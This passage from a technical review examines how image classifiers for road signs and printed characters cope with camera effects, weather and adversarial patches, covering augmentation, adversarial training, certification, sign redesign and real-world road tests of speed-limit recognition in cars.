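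A generator trained on one dataset can also help train a classifier for another. A generator that had learned brightness changes from GTSRB helped raise a CURE-TSR classifier's accuracy on dark signs from 47.6% to 73.0%. Two generators can be applied in sequence to imitate combined effects. This raised accuracy from 13.6% to 49.9% on house numbers that were both brighter and lower in contrast than the training images.

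These results depend on the quality of the generator. Robey and colleagues saved copies of a generator at different stages of its training and used each copy to train a classifier. The earliest copy produced only random noise, and its classifier did about as well as one with ordinary training. Classifiers trained with later copies did steadily better.

Martínez-Martínez and colleagues compared the methods again on CURE-TSR's snow and rain. Step-by-step search took the longest to train. It did no better than random conditions in the heaviest snow, but in the heaviest rain it reached 70.2%, compared with 66.1% for random conditions. The classifier that scored 70.2% had trained on level 2 rain. Training on level 5 rain gave only 62.8%, so training on the worst conditions does not always give the best results in them. One possible reason is that very heavy rain hides so much of the sign that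 the network can learn little from the image.

Both studies also tested AugMix, a popular method that mixes several general-purpose alterations, such as rotations and colour changes. It did badly in both, but the results are poor evidence against it. Its accuracy in the heaviest rain was 29.7%, about half the score of ordinary training, but Martínez-Martínez and colleagues had replaced the part of AugMix that rewards consistent answers. In a test by Robey and colleagues on 50 categories of everyday objects, AugMix scored about 1% or less under three kinds of damage. Guessing would give about 2%, so something had probably gone wrong in the set-up.

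### Adversarial training and natural damage

Adversarial training uses the same kind of worst-case search, but over pixel changes within a bound ε:

minimise the average over (x, y) of [ maximum over |δ| ≤ ε of loss(f(x + δ), y) ]

Everyday camera effects far exceed these bounds, so adversarial training is not guaranteed to help against them. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) discuss an experiment on small photographs in which it helped against noise and many kinds of blur but lowered accuracy under fog and changes in contrast. Under the strongest change in contrast, accuracy was 85.66% with ordinary training and 55.29% with adversarial training.

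Yin and colleagues explain this by the patterns that a network uses. Noise and blur mainly affect fine patterns, and adversarial training teaches a network to rely on broad ones instead. Fog and contrast changes affect mostly the broad patterns. For contrast, this follows from the formula. If *m* is the average brightness and *g* the contrast setting, the change to the image is

x′ − x = (g − 1) · (x − m)

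This is a weaker or inverted copy of the picture itself, and natural pictures consist mainly of broad patterns.

To test the explanation, the researchers added noise of equal strength in different patterns. The ordinary network made less than half as many errors as the adversarially trained one when the noise contained only the broadest patterns, but the adversarially trained network did much better when the noise contained only fine patterns.

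Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise with the same mix of broad and fine patterns as fog. By this explanation, the training should have prepared the network for fog, but its accuracy in the thickest fog fell from 74% to 46%. The arrangement of the patterns evidently matters as well as their width.

*A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) reports that adversarially trained networks were less accurate than ordinary ones on damaged images of handwritten digits. On larger photographs, fog and contrast changes again reduced accuracy the most.

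Kireev and colleagues then showed that the choice of ε explains part of the disagreement between studies. On small photographs, average accuracy over 15 kinds of damage was 74.5% with ordinary training, 73.8% with the usual ε of 8/255, and 82.7% with an ε of 1/255. A large ε lowers accuracy on clean images, which also lowers it on damaged ones. Even with the smaller ε, accuracy under fog and contrast changes fell, and on larger photographs the average gain was less than one point.

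Work since 2025 has refined these findings without contradicting them. *Generalist++* (2025) reports 77.76% accuracy on small photographs with the most severe damage, compared with 75.20% for standard adversarial training. *Deep Positive-Negative Prototypes for Adversarially Robust Discriminative Prototypical Learning* (2025) reports an average gain of 0.57% over the next-best method. Both papers compare only forms of adversarial training, so they do not show whether any of these forms beats ordinary training.

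Other recent experiments support the link to broad and fine patterns. *Mimicking Human Visual Development for Learning Robust Image Representations* (2025) describes training that starts with blurred images and gradually sharpens them. This method improved accuracy under noise, blur, snow and frost but reduced it under changes in brightness and contrast, the same trade-off as adversarial training. It added about 1% to the training time, whereas adversarial training at least doubles the computation.

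The trade-off also depends on the task. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) found that, in tasks where texture identifies the object, ordinary networks relied on broad patterns, so blur did little harm but fog did a lot. Removing the broadest patterns from the images raised accuracy under fog by up to 40%, but the networks then relied on finer patterns and became more vulnerable to damage to those. A sign classifier may rely on a different mix of broad and fine patterns, since signs have large areas of colour as well as small digits.

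There is still no complete theory, and *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) notes that large comparisons have contradicted several explanations based on a network's preference for one kind of feature. In *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, Wang, Pan and Wang (2026) study misleading clues that usually accompany the right label, such as shade if most training photographs of one sign were taken in it. In their calculations, adversarial changes could make a classifier rely on such a clue more or less, depending on how reliable the clue was in training and how easily the classifier could recognise the real feature. They confirmed this only on artificial data.

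The few results for road signs are mostly negative. In Robey's two tests with real signs, adversarial training lowered accuracy by 3 to 6 points, although it raised accuracy on house numbers by 2 to 6 points. In the heaviest simulated rain, Martínez-Martínez and colleagues measured 54.0% accuracy with adversarial training, compared with 57.9% with ordinary training. They limited the adversarial perturbations to 8/255, while the experiments in Robey's thesis used a limit of 0.3, or about 76/255. A limit near 1/255 might work better on signs.

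Uniform changes in brightness and contrast are simpler to correct. The normalisation that protected the CURE-TSR classifiers against darkening cancels any change that multiplies every pixel value by the same factor. Subtracting each image's average brightness before normalising also cancels any change that adds the same amount to every pixel value. These corrections are exact only if no pixel reaches black or white, and neither removes a shadow across half the sign.

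### Certificates for camera settings

The methods so far improve average accuracy but don't guarantee a correct answer on any particular image. A certificate would prove that the classifier reads that image correctly at every setting of the acquisition model within a stated range, such as all rotations up to 5° or all gains from 0.8 to 1.2.

For brightness and a very simple classifier, the proof takes one line. Let the right label's lead over its closest rival be a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant:

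L(I) = v₁I₁ + v₂I₂ + … + vₙIₙ + c

Suppose the weighted sum is 3 for a particular sign, the weights add up to 4, and c = −1, so the lead is 2. After a change in gain and offset, it becomes

L(g·I + b) = 3g + 4b − 1

For gains from 0.8 to 1.2 and offsets from −0.1 to 0.1, the lead's lowest value is 2.4 − 0.4 − 1 = 1. This is positive, so no combination of gain and offset in these ranges can change the classifier's answer, provided no pixel reaches black or white.

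An ordinary pixel certificate could fail on the same example. If the sign's brightest pixel is 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, these settings can change it by 0.24, so the bound ε has to be at least that large. If the absolute values of the weights add up to 10, the lead could fall by 2.4 and become negative. The pixel certificate has to allow for every pixel changing in the most harmful direction, which no change in gain and offset would produce.

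Rotation is harder because each pixel changes in a complicated way as edges pass over it. A program can divide the range of angles into narrow slices and prove the result for each. The certificates for the provably robust digit classifier described earlier cover pixel changes of up to 10% of the brightness range. A sharp edge 10 pixels from the centre of a digit moves 0.17 pixels per degree of rotation, which can change a pixel by about 17% of that range. The certificates therefore cover rotations of only about half a degree either way.

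Nine such proofs, each centred on a different angle, would cover every rotation up to 5° either way. That is practical for one setting, but a homography has eight. Dividing the range of each into nine slices would require 9⁸, or about 43 million, proofs per character, and the slices would have to be even narrower because several settings can change the same pixel. Testing a few thousand random views takes far less computation, but it could miss a view that causes an error.

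*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* extends certification to more realistic changes in appearance, with experiments on handwritten digits and small photographs. The proof covers only images that the model of these changes can produce, so it does not apply to a real photograph with glare or moiré that the model leaves out. Robey and colleagues acknowledge that nothing guarantees that a learned generator reflects natural conditions.

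### Repairing or discarding poor images

Software can also try to repair an image before classification. The denoiser for ballot scans described earlier restored most of the lost accuracy because it was trained on pairs of images from before and after printing. General-purpose smoothing is less successful. Kaur, Karmakar and Imran (2026), in *Filtering-out poor-quality images for data preparation*, tried two standard smoothing filters on CURE-TSR. On images with lens blur, accuracy was 86.9% without smoothing and 70% to 73% with it. Smoothing averages neighbouring pixels, so it adds blur.

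The researchers' own method discards poor images from both training and testing. It scores each image's quality with SSIM, which measures how closely the image resembles a reference in brightness, contrast and structure. For each kind of damage, a program tries several minimum scores on a set of historical images and keeps the one that gives the highest accuracy while leaving enough images. The table shows the results.

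| Effect | Historical images discarded | Test accuracy without filtering | Test accuracy with filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lens blur | 80% | 86.9% | 91.3% |
| Shadow | 80% | 95.0% | 95.3% |
| Dirty lens | 20% | 94.2% | 94.3% |
| Darkness | 20% | 95.6% | 94.5% |
| Snow | 20% | 0.7% | 95.1% |
| Rain | 0% | 92.6% | 92.6% |
| Average | – | 77.5% | 93.8% |

The average gain of 16 points comes almost entirely from snow. Without snow, the average rises only from 92.9% to 93.6%. The snow result is doubtful. If a classifier correctly classifies 95.1% of the best four-fifths of the images, it must be right on at least 76% of the whole set, even if it gets all the others wrong. An accuracy of 0.7%, far below random guessing among 14 types of sign, suggests that the training without filtering had failed.

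The gain for lens blur is more believable, but the system may have achieved it by discarding most of the blurred images. Kaur and colleagues give the share of discarded images only for the historical set. If the share was the same in testing, the system classified about 18% of all blurred signs correctly (91.3% of the one-fifth it kept), compared with 87% for the unfiltered classifier.

Two other problems limit the study's practical value. SSIM requires a reference image, normally an undamaged version of the same picture, which a car on the road does not have. The paper also states that the historical images show seven types of sign and the test images show the other seven. A classifier cannot identify types it was not trained on, so either this description or the account of the test must be incomplete.

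### Which gains hold on real captures

The methods differ widely in how much of their evidence comes from real captures.

| Method | Real photographs or scans | Images altered by software |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated captures | Trained only on artificial German signs: 98.3%; trained on real ones: 99.9% | Strong blur: from about 20% to over 80% |
| Learned variation | German signs, dark to bright: from 40.3% to 48.3–64.8% | Heaviest haze on signs: from 47.5% to 70.1% |
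| Adversarial training | German signs, dark to bright: from 40.3% to 34.7% | Small photographs, 15 kinds of damage: from 74.5% to 82.7% with a bound of 1/255 |
| Certificates | – | Proofs cover only modelled images |
| Trained denoiser | Scanned ballot bubbles, simplest neural network: from 75.0% to 100% | – |
| Discarding poor images | – | Lens blur on signs: from 86.9% to 91.3% |

Learned variation has the most direct support on real road signs, but only for brightness and contrast. The result for artificial signs shows that a classifier can learn from a simulator and read real photographs. It does not show how much each simulated effect contributed, or how well the classifier would handle severe blur. The ballot denoiser worked on real scans, but it had trained on output from the same kind of equipment.

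Results from other kinds of photographs are mixed. Kireev and colleagues cite one study in which better performance on artificially damaged images did not necessarily carry over to real changes in images, and another in which training against artificial blur also helped with naturally blurred photographs.

Researchers could use the paired recordings of number plates described earlier to test training on simulated motion blur directly. They could add artificial blur to the sharp frames, train a reader on them, and test it on the blurred frames that the second camera recorded at the same moment. Comparing its accuracy with that of a reader trained on real blurred frames would show how much accuracy is lost by simulating the blur.

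## Redesigning characters and signs for machine reading

Designers can make a typeface, parts label or road sign easier for machines to recognize in camera images, whereas better training and image repair leave the object unchanged. Typographers did this by hand in the 1960s with OCR-A, a typeface of simplified letters for the scanners of the time. Since 2020, researchers have used software to search for helpful design changes, mostly by reversing the methods attackers use to make machines misread images.

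### Unadversarial examples

An attacker searches for the change δ that makes a classifier's loss as large as possible. Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Unadversarial Examples*, made it as small as possible instead:

choose δ to minimise the average over (x, y) of loss(f(x + δ), y)

The classifier *f* stays the same, and δ is a sticker with one design per category. To design the sticker for "tiger", a program starts with a random pattern, pastes it onto photographs of tigers at random positions, sizes and angles, and repeatedly adjusts it to reduce the loss. In a second version, the program designs the whole surface of a three-dimensional object.

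The researchers added the stickers to photographs of everyday things and then applied the 15 corruptions of ImageNet-C, which damaged the stickers as well. Stickers that covered 5% of the image raised accuracy by an average of 31.7 percentage points, although they had been designed without any blur, noise or weather. QR codes that encoded the category did much worse. Training a classifier to use patches of random noise, one for each category, also worked much less well than designing the stickers to suit the network.

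In a simulator, the researchers placed a warplane, a minibus, a container ship and a truck in a virtual city and viewed each from 1,000 camera positions at five locations. A classifier recognised the objects more often with redesigned surfaces than with ordinary ones, in both clear and bad weather. A simulated drone also landed faster and more reliably on a redesigned landing pad.

For the test with real objects, they printed four stickers on an inkjet printer and taped them to two toys and two household objects. They photographed each object with a phone from 18 positions, with and without its sticker.

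| Object | Recognised without sticker | Recognised with sticker |
|---|---|---|
| Toy racing car | 22% | 83% |
| Eggnog container | 22% | 44% |
| Coffee pot | 39% | 56% |
| Toy warplane | 67% | 83% |

Over all 72 pairs of photographs, the number of correct answers rose from 27 to 48. The racing car accounts for 11 of the 21 extra correct answers, and the warplane for only three. The experiment also doesn't show whether the sticker made the car easier to identify or the classifier identified the sticker instead of the car.

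### How A5 redesigns a character

Salman's stickers protect against accidental damage. Frosio and Kautz developed A5 ("Adversarial Augmentation Against Adversarial Attacks") to make printed characters that also resist a deliberate attack on the image file.

The program starts with the character's ordinary shape *w* and adds a defensive change δw, which makes some points darker and others lighter. Frosio and Kautz allowed any point to change from black to white or from white to black, so the search did not limit how much a shape could differ from the original.

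The program then passes the altered shape through the acquisition model with random settings:

x = A(w + δw)

The settings vary within the ranges listed earlier, such as rotation up to 5°, blur up to σ = 1 pixel and noise up to 25/255. A perspective distortion scale of up to 0.25 moves each corner of the 128×128-pixel images inwards by up to 16 pixels. Colour jitter of 0.1 multiplies brightness and contrast by factors between 0.9 and 1.1.

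Next comes the attack, a change of up to ε to each pixel of the captured image *x*. As for certified error, the program calculates the lowest possible score for the right label and the highest possible score for each wrong label *j*. The difference is the margin mⱼ, which is positive when label *j* cannot win. The loss for the worst case is

E(x) = log(1 + Σ e^(−mⱼ)), summed over all wrong labels j

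With a single rival, a margin of 2 gives a loss of 0.13 and a margin of −2 gives 2.13. The search for the new shapes is then

choose δw to minimise the average over A of E(A(w + δw))

At each step the program works backwards from the loss, through the classifier and the simulated camera, to find which points of the character should become darker or lighter. It keeps one shape per character and adjusts that shape to suit many captures. One variant keeps the classifier fixed, while the other adjusts it together with the shapes.

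Frosio and Kautz applied both variants to 62 characters, with ε equal to a tenth of the brightness range.

| Method | Error | Certified error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier, ordinary characters | 0.89% | 100% |
| Certified training, ordinary characters | 3.85% | 13.85% |
| Certified training, redesigned characters | 3.08% | 11.84% |
| Characters and classifier trained together | 0.73% | 4.20% |

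Changing the shapes alone reduced certified error by about a seventh. Training the shapes and classifier together reduced it by 70% and also brought clean error below that of the ordinary classifier. This is unusual, because certified training normally lowers accuracy somewhat.

Part of that improvement may come from the training rather than the shapes. Joint training used 10,500 rounds of 60 simulated captures, or 630,000 images, after the classifier had completed its certified training. It also prepared the classifier for pixel changes of 0.125, while the earlier training had gone up to 0.2, and a smaller bound usually reduces clean accuracy less. A fair comparison would give a classifier the same extra training on ordinary characters, but Frosio and Kautz do not report one.

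The method also needs a classifier that already has some resistance to attack. In a related experiment with the digit classifiers described earlier, the program was given the correct label and altered each image directly, by up to 0.4 per pixel. This cut certified error from 5.41% to 0.60% for a classifier with certified training. For an ordinary classifier, certified error stayed at 100%, and error under an actual attack fell only from 89% to 86%.

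### What the certificate proves

For one simulated capture, with its random settings already drawn, the certificate proves that

f(A(w + δw) + δ) = y for every δ with |δ| ≤ 0.1

The perturbation δ is outside the brackets of *A*, so it changes the image file after capture. The proof covers every such change within the bound, but it does not cover a new capture of the same character. For the characters and classifier trained together, the true error under the worst attack on the simulated captures is between 0.73% and 4.20%.

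A certificate for one photograph may not cover the next, even if the camera has not moved, because noise changes the pixels. If each capture has independent noise with a standard deviation of 25 steps, the difference between two captures has a standard deviation of about 35. Nearly half the pixels then differ by more than the 25.5 steps that the certificate allows, so the second capture needs its own proof.

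The certificate does not cover a pen stroke or a sticker on the paper either, because A would apply to that change too, as in A(w + δw + δ). Frosio and Kautz did not test physical attacks. They simulated every capture rather than printing and photographing the redesigned characters, and they proposed road signs as an application but did not test them.

### Why the search needs a simulated camera

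A search that works directly on image files could find shapes that fail behind a camera. The earlier point about blur and linear classifiers applies to designers as well as attackers. Suppose a linear classifier's weights for the right label alternate between 1.1 and −0.9 from one column of pixels to the next. On the file, the best change of one unit per pixel raises one column and lowers its neighbour, for a gain of

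(1.1 + 0.9) / 2 = 1.0 per pixel

Gaussian blur with σ = 1 pixel leaves 0.7% of such an alternating pattern, so the gain after capture is only 0.007 per pixel. Raising every column equally would gain just 0.1 per pixel in the file, but blur doesn't weaken a uniform change, so the gain after capture would still be 0.1, or 14 times as much. A search will therefore select the uniform change only if it includes the blur, and will otherwise select the alternating columns.

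The experiment on handwritten digits, which included no simulated camera, also supports this. The program mostly added contrast and sharpened the edges of the digits, and blur weakens sharp edges first. Salman's stickers are evidence against it, since they helped under blur even though the search for them included none. Their random positions and sizes may have been enough to make them work under blur, since averaging over many views favours broad patterns. Frosio and Kautz did not publish a search for characters without *A*, so it is unknown how much worse those shapes would be.

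Including *A* helps only with the effects it contains. The simulated characters come in images 128 pixels wide, and the acquisition model does not shrink them. In the earlier example of a photographed page, a lower-case letter is 29 pixels high, so a notch 2 pixels wide in the simulation would be less than half a pixel wide. Spreading ink could also close the notch before the page is photographed.

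### Redesigned road signs

*RED* (Yang, 2024) comes closest to a physical test of the idea on road signs. It replaced the plain background of each sign with a grid of coloured squares. The design suits a defence against stickers in which software classifies small parts of the image one at a time, with the rest hidden, and takes a majority vote, so a sticker can spoil only the votes of the parts it touches.

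This defence is weak on today's signs because a small piece of a stop sign may be entirely red. With 13% of the image visible, the classifier identified 50% of American signs, and a 3×3 grid of colours raised this to 96%. German signs needed larger pieces. With 20% of the image visible, the grid raised accuracy from 71% to 98%.

Yang printed 22 colours, photographed them in different light and from different distances, and took perspective distortions from real photographs of signs to make the simulated captures realistic. After the search, Yang printed eight of the signs on boards about 40 by 46 cm and photographed each about 50 times, at different places and times of day and in different weather. The table gives accuracy with the voting defence when a rectangular patch covers part of the image.

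| Signs | Patch size | Current design | New design, simulated | New design, printed and photographed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 10% | 75% | 99% | 99% |
| American | 30% | 63% | 94% | 95% |
| German | 10% | 91% | 99% | 98% |
| German | 30% | 87% | 99% | 99% |

Across all the attacks in the study, the results for printed signs are within two points of the simulated ones. This is good evidence that coloured squares survive printing and photography, as expected of such broad patterns. It is weaker evidence about attacks, because Yang describes printing the signs but not the patches, which may have been added to the photographs digitally. The attacks also look weak in places. On German signs of the current design, a 10% patch raised the voting classifier's accuracy from 84% to 91%, when a successful attack should lower it.

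*Redesigning Traffic Signs to Mitigate Machine-Learning Patch Attacks* (2024) keeps the usual outlines and borders of seven signs, including "no overtaking" and "slippery road", and changes only the symbols and their colours. For each sign, a program first chose either the current symbol or one of five alternatives. It then alternated between adversarial training of the classifier and small changes to the colours, using simulated camera images with effects such as noise, motion blur and darkness.

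The attacks changed every pixel by up to 8/255, or added four coloured stickers that together covered about 5% of the image. The classifiers for the old and new designs both had adversarial training.

| Network | Attack | Clean accuracy, old design | Clean accuracy, new design | Robust accuracy, old design | Robust accuracy, new design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | Pixel changes | 87.8% | 93.5% | 49.3% | 74.4% |
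| VGG | Pixel changes | 88.0% | 93.3% | 48.6% | 73.9% |
| MobileNet | Pixel changes | 77.3% | 89.3% | 28.1% | 60.6% |
| ResNet | Stickers | 95.8% | 97.1% | 67.5% | 83.9% |
| MobileNet | Stickers | 92.5% | 95.6% | 45.3% | 69.9% |

Even with the best new design, the stickers caused about one image in six to be misread. Most of the gain came from colour. The search gave the symbols strong colours, close to the extremes of what a screen can show, but assigning such colours at random did worse than improving the symbols alone.

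These robust accuracies have not been proven. A verification program given up to ten minutes per image could not certify any of the images that had survived the pixel attack on ResNet.

The study applied its stickers only in software. It argues that printing would weaken them, so real signs would do at least as well. This is plausible for attacks designed on files, many of which weaken when printed. But the printing-aware attack on six photographs described earlier worked better on paper than on files, so real signs could do worse than they did in the digital test.

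The simulated captures are also an imperfect substitute for photographs. A classifier trained in the ordinary way on simulated images of the seven current signs correctly classified 93.3% of simulated test images but 79.5% of real ones. Nobody can make that comparison for the new signs yet, because they are not on any roads.

### Human readers and existing standards

Above all, drivers must be able to understand a sign. In the same study, 108 people viewed simulated photographs of current and redesigned signs and chose each sign's meaning from seven options. They were right 94% of the time with the current design, 93% with signs designed to resist stickers and 90% with signs designed to resist pixel changes. Only the drop from 94% to 90% was statistically significant.

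The participants had seen a legend with all the signs before they started, and nobody was driving. The result therefore shows that people can tell the new signs apart once they know them, but not how a driver would react to one on first sight, at speed. The study lists colour blindness as an open problem, which matters because the new designs rely heavily on colour. Machines may have a similar difficulty, since one of the two detectors tested on CURE-TSD found almost no signs when software removed the colour from the video.

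Yang reports no test with human readers. A stop sign covered in coloured squares loses the red background that drivers recognise from a distance. Frosio and Kautz describe their changes to the characters as slight, but they did not ask anyone to read them either. A reading test on a few printed pages could show whether people can still read a redesigned font.

Changing a national sign standard also affects the cars already on the road. In *Comparing the Machine Readability of Traffic Sign Pictograms in Austria and Germany*, Maletzky, Thumfart and Wruß (2021) studied a proposed Austrian redesign meant to help human readers. They put current Austrian, proposed Austrian and German symbols into the same simulated photographs of 24 signs, with identical damage, and trained separate classifiers on each design.

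The classifiers were 98.9%, 98.7% and 98.9% accurate on the designs they were trained on, but accuracy dropped by 15 to 23 percentage points on other designs. A classifier trained on the current Austrian signs read only 80.2% of the proposed ones correctly, although a person would hardly notice some of the differences. The losses were concentrated in a few signs. The same classifier identified the new version of one sign for trucks with trailers only 12% of the time, often mistaking it for the sign about animal-drawn vehicles.

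Maletzky and colleagues deliberately trained each classifier on a single design, while makers of driver assistance systems train theirs on signs from many countries, so a real car would probably lose less accuracy on a new design. Their method generates training images from the drawings alone, so manufacturers could update their software before the first new sign goes up. Cars that never receive the update would still have to read the new signs, and updated cars would have to read both designs until the old signs are replaced.

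Redrawing symbols may also bring only limited gains. Under ordinary damage, classifiers trained on three quite different sets of symbols showed no measurable difference in scores when each was tested on the set it had learned. The large gains in the later studies were under attack, and they depend on a freedom to change colours that a sign authority may not want to give.

*Redesigning Traffic Signs to Mitigate Machine-Learning Patch Attacks* concludes that its approach is not ready for real roads. The study covers seven signs, while Germany's benchmark alone has 43, and distinct colours become harder to find as the number of signs grows. It suggests number plates as an easier case. Redesign is even easier for a company that prints its own labels and reads them with its own software, because it can change the font and the classifier together.

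### Designs that fit one classifier

The designer of a road sign does not know which networks will read it. Frosio and Kautz say they do not know whether their characters would help a classifier other than the one in the search. For the redesigned signs with new symbols and colours, however, classifiers trained from scratch on the finished designs mostly came within about 3 points of the robust accuracy of those that had taken part in the search, so the benefit is in the signs and not only in one trained network. But these new classifiers had learned the new designs, and a car's older software would not have.

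Stickers are harder to design for networks that were not trained on them. In *Defensive Patches for Robust Recognition in the Physical World*, Wang, Yin and colleagues (2022) propose a patterned border that surrounds a sign without covering its face, which avoids most of the conflict with sign standards. The border takes up a fifth of the image. They design it using four networks at once and favour the features on which all four agree.

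Wang, Yin and colleagues compared their borders with Salman's stickers on damaged photographs of everyday objects. With a sticker designed for it alone, the network VGG reached 98.2% accuracy. When the researchers designed Salman's stickers for several networks together, VGG's accuracy fell to 70.4%, and ResNet-50 reached only 62.6%. Much of a sticker's benefit seems to depend on tailoring it to a single network. Wang, Yin and colleagues report that their borders outperformed earlier methods by more than 20 points on average in digital and physical tests.

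All these methods help a classifier label a sign that has already been located. Si, Li and colleagues (2023) extend the idea to detectors in *Angelic Patches for Improving Third-Party Object Detector Performance*. They place a patch on every object of interest and optimise it to improve both the label and the position of the box the detector draws.

Marks that identify a sign so strongly could also be misused. The search for one of Salman's stickers uses only images of its own category, so nothing in the search prevents the sticker from producing the same label on a different object. If a border makes classifiers label a sign as 80 km/h with high confidence, a copy of it around a 30 km/h sign might produce the same label. An attacker would not need to compute a pattern, because the road authority would have published one that already works in rain, at an angle and on several networks.

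## How deployed sign and plate readers perform

The speed limit that a sign recognition system shows on the dashboard can be wrong even when the camera works perfectly. The car's digital map may be out of date, or the software may read a sign correctly but misjudge whether it applies to that road or lane. Most road tests record only the displayed limit, so testers often have to infer what caused an error.

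### Thatcham's road tests

In June 2026, Thatcham Research, a British vehicle testing organisation, published road tests of intelligent speed assistance (ISA). ISA displays the current speed limit and warns drivers who exceed it. It gets the limit from a camera, a map or both.

Auto Express' *In-car speed limit warning tech fails to read road signs* reports that the worst of three cars failed at 25% of speed limit changes. The testers spent more than three weeks driving an MG ZS, a BMW i5 and a Tesla Model Y for just over 4,500 miles (about 7,200 km) on many kinds of road. At every change of limit, they recorded whether the car displayed the new one. They ignored delays of up to two seconds, according to Autocar's *Call for action as speed limit assist tech fails real-world tests*, and counted both wrong limits and missed changes as failures.

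| Car | Correct, by distance driven | Correct, by changes of limit |
|---|---|---|
| MG ZS | 91.3% | 74.3% |
| Tesla Model Y | nearly 98% | 82.6% |
| BMW i5 | 98.4% | 90.3% |

The two measures differ because many errors are short. Suppose a car drives 95 km on open roads and 5 km through five villages, and misses the lower limit in each village. It is right for 95% of the distance but at only half of the ten changes, since the limit it never stopped displaying becomes correct again at each exit. If every error starts at a missed change, then

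share of distance wrong = share of changes missed × (average length of an error / average distance between changes)

The last factor is 8.7 / 25.7, or about a third, for the MG and about a sixth for the BMW. Either the cars soon corrected their readings, or most of the changes they missed were on short stretches.

Thatcham engineer Yousif Al-Ani told Auto Express that the Tesla struggled in the countryside, where its map data was poorer, and with LED speed limit signs. The countryside problem is a map error, but the camera probably misread the LED signs, perhaps because of the flicker described earlier.

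All three cars also displayed limits that do not exist in UK law (5, 10, 15 and 100 mph), as Awan (2026) reports in *Real-world testing reveals weaknesses in intelligent speed assist approval framework*. Signs for the three lowest speeds are common on private land, so the camera may have read some of them correctly but applied them to the wrong road. The 100 mph limit more likely came from a misread digit or a marking on a lorry.

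The Tesla's errors were usually 10 mph, while the BMW made the fewest errors but usually much larger ones. None of the three press accounts divides the errors by cause or describes the light and weather, so the percentages measure each system as a whole, not just its camera. Thatcham estimates that the three systems represent about 10% of those in new cars.

Awan and Autocar both say ISA has been mandatory in new UK cars since July 2024, which seems to be wrong for most of the country. RAC's *Intelligent Speed Assistance mandatory on all new cars from Sunday 7 July* says UK law did not require it then, and Brake's *Transport Secretary urged to act on vehicle safety* describes the European rules as taking effect in Northern Ireland but not in Great Britain.

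### Correct readings, wrong limits

A test in Belgium shows more clearly that reading a sign is only part of the task. *Tesla's supervised self-driving system often misreads speed limits, Belgian safety group finds* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes how the road safety group Johanna.be drove a Tesla with the company's supervised self-driving system for about 400 km in July 2026. The screen showed that the car had recognised 30 km/h signs at the roadside, yet it often displayed a limit of 50 km/h. On most of the 30 km/h stretches the car drove too fast, at an average of 44 km/h.

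The camera had therefore read the sign correctly, despite the word "misreads" in the headline. The error came from the map or from the rules that combine map and camera data. A sign at the entrance to a 30 km/h zone applies to every street inside it, so software that cancels the limit at the next junction would make this kind of error. Johanna.be campaigns for pedestrians and cyclists and tested for only three days, so its results are better evidence that the error occurs than of how often it occurs.

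Road tests by the German technology site heise found errors of all three kinds. Schwarzer, in *Traffic sign recognition and ISA*, describes a camera error in a BMW iX2, which read every sign correctly except one on an overhead gantry when the sun was low. Some cars took symbols on lorry tarpaulins for speed limits, a mistake about what counts as a road sign. Many cars also receive new maps only every 18 months, so the dashboard may still show the old limit on a road where it changed last year. Schwarzer gives no error rates, but the testers had to switch the function off in an MG4 because it was wrong so often.

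### Seventeen cars on a closed road

The best evidence about cameras comes from a test with new, clean signs. In *Analysis of Market-Ready Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Cars*, Babić, Babić and colleagues (2021) drove 17 cars from 14 brands along a campus road in Zagreb. They placed four speed limit signs and three no-overtaking signs, each 60 cm wide, on straight sections. The cars drove at 40 to 60 km/h in sunny weather with no other traffic. Each car passed the signs once in their normal form and once after each of eight alterations with paper or graffiti.

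| Signs | Correct | Not displayed | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 73% | 22% | 5% |
| Red border covered in black | 59% | 36% | 5% |
| Small changes to the symbol, first version | 20% | 53% | 27% |
| Small changes to the symbol, second version | 4% | 82% | 14% |
| Half of the sign covered, or graffiti | 0–1% | 98–100% | 0–1% |

In the first row, most of the signs that cars did not display were no-overtaking signs, which some cars are not designed to show. For the speed limit signs alone, Babić and colleagues list 68 readings, of which 58 were correct, four were missing and six were wrong. The misread rate for unaltered speed limits was therefore 9%, almost twice the 5% in the study's summary.

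All six errors involved the 90 and 100 km/h signs. Four cars misread the 90 sign, and two of them also misread the 100 sign, while no car misread 50 or 60. One car displayed 90 as 30. When the researchers covered the red borders and drove past again, five of the six errors recurred at the same signs, and the car that had made the sixth recognised no signs at all. Random camera noise would not produce such a regular pattern.

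These cars may confuse certain digits, or they may have rejected 90 and 100 as implausible on a small campus road and displayed something else. Babić and colleagues could not determine from the test which explanation is right, because the manufacturers gave them no technical details.

Small alterations misled cars far more often than the sophisticated stickers, which mostly failed against production cars in the study described earlier. After a piece of paper made the 60 on a speed limit sign look like an 80, nine of the 17 cars displayed a wrong limit and none displayed 60. The two results are compatible because the paper changed the digit itself, and a person might have misread it too.

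### Recognition at higher speed

Higher speed leaves less time to read a sign and increases motion blur. Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Experimental Study on the Performance of Motor Vehicles' Intelligent Speed Assist System*, measured when one car recognised a speed limit sign on a dry test track.

| Speed | Car's position at recognition | Time relative to passing the sign |
|---|---|---|
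| 53 km/h | 2.0 m before the sign | −0.15 s |
| 56 km/h | 0.5 m before | −0.02 s |
| 64 km/h | 0.6 m after | +0.04 s |
| 68 km/h | 0.9 m after | +0.05 s |

Yan and colleagues suggest that signs are harder to recognise at higher speed, but a fixed processing time would explain most of the delay just as well, even if the images were equally clear. Suppose the car always reads the sign from an image taken 12 m before it, and displays the limit 0.68 seconds later. At 53 km/h the car travels 10 m in that time and displays the limit 2 m before the sign. At 68 km/h it travels 12.8 m and displays the limit 0.8 m after the sign.

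The difference is 0.2 seconds, which hardly matters to a driver. The test covered one car and no speed above 68 km/h, so it gives little indication of what happens on a motorway.

### What approval requires

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) sets out the European approval rules for ISA. The technical requirements, in the *Annex to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2021), include two main tests of speed limit recognition.

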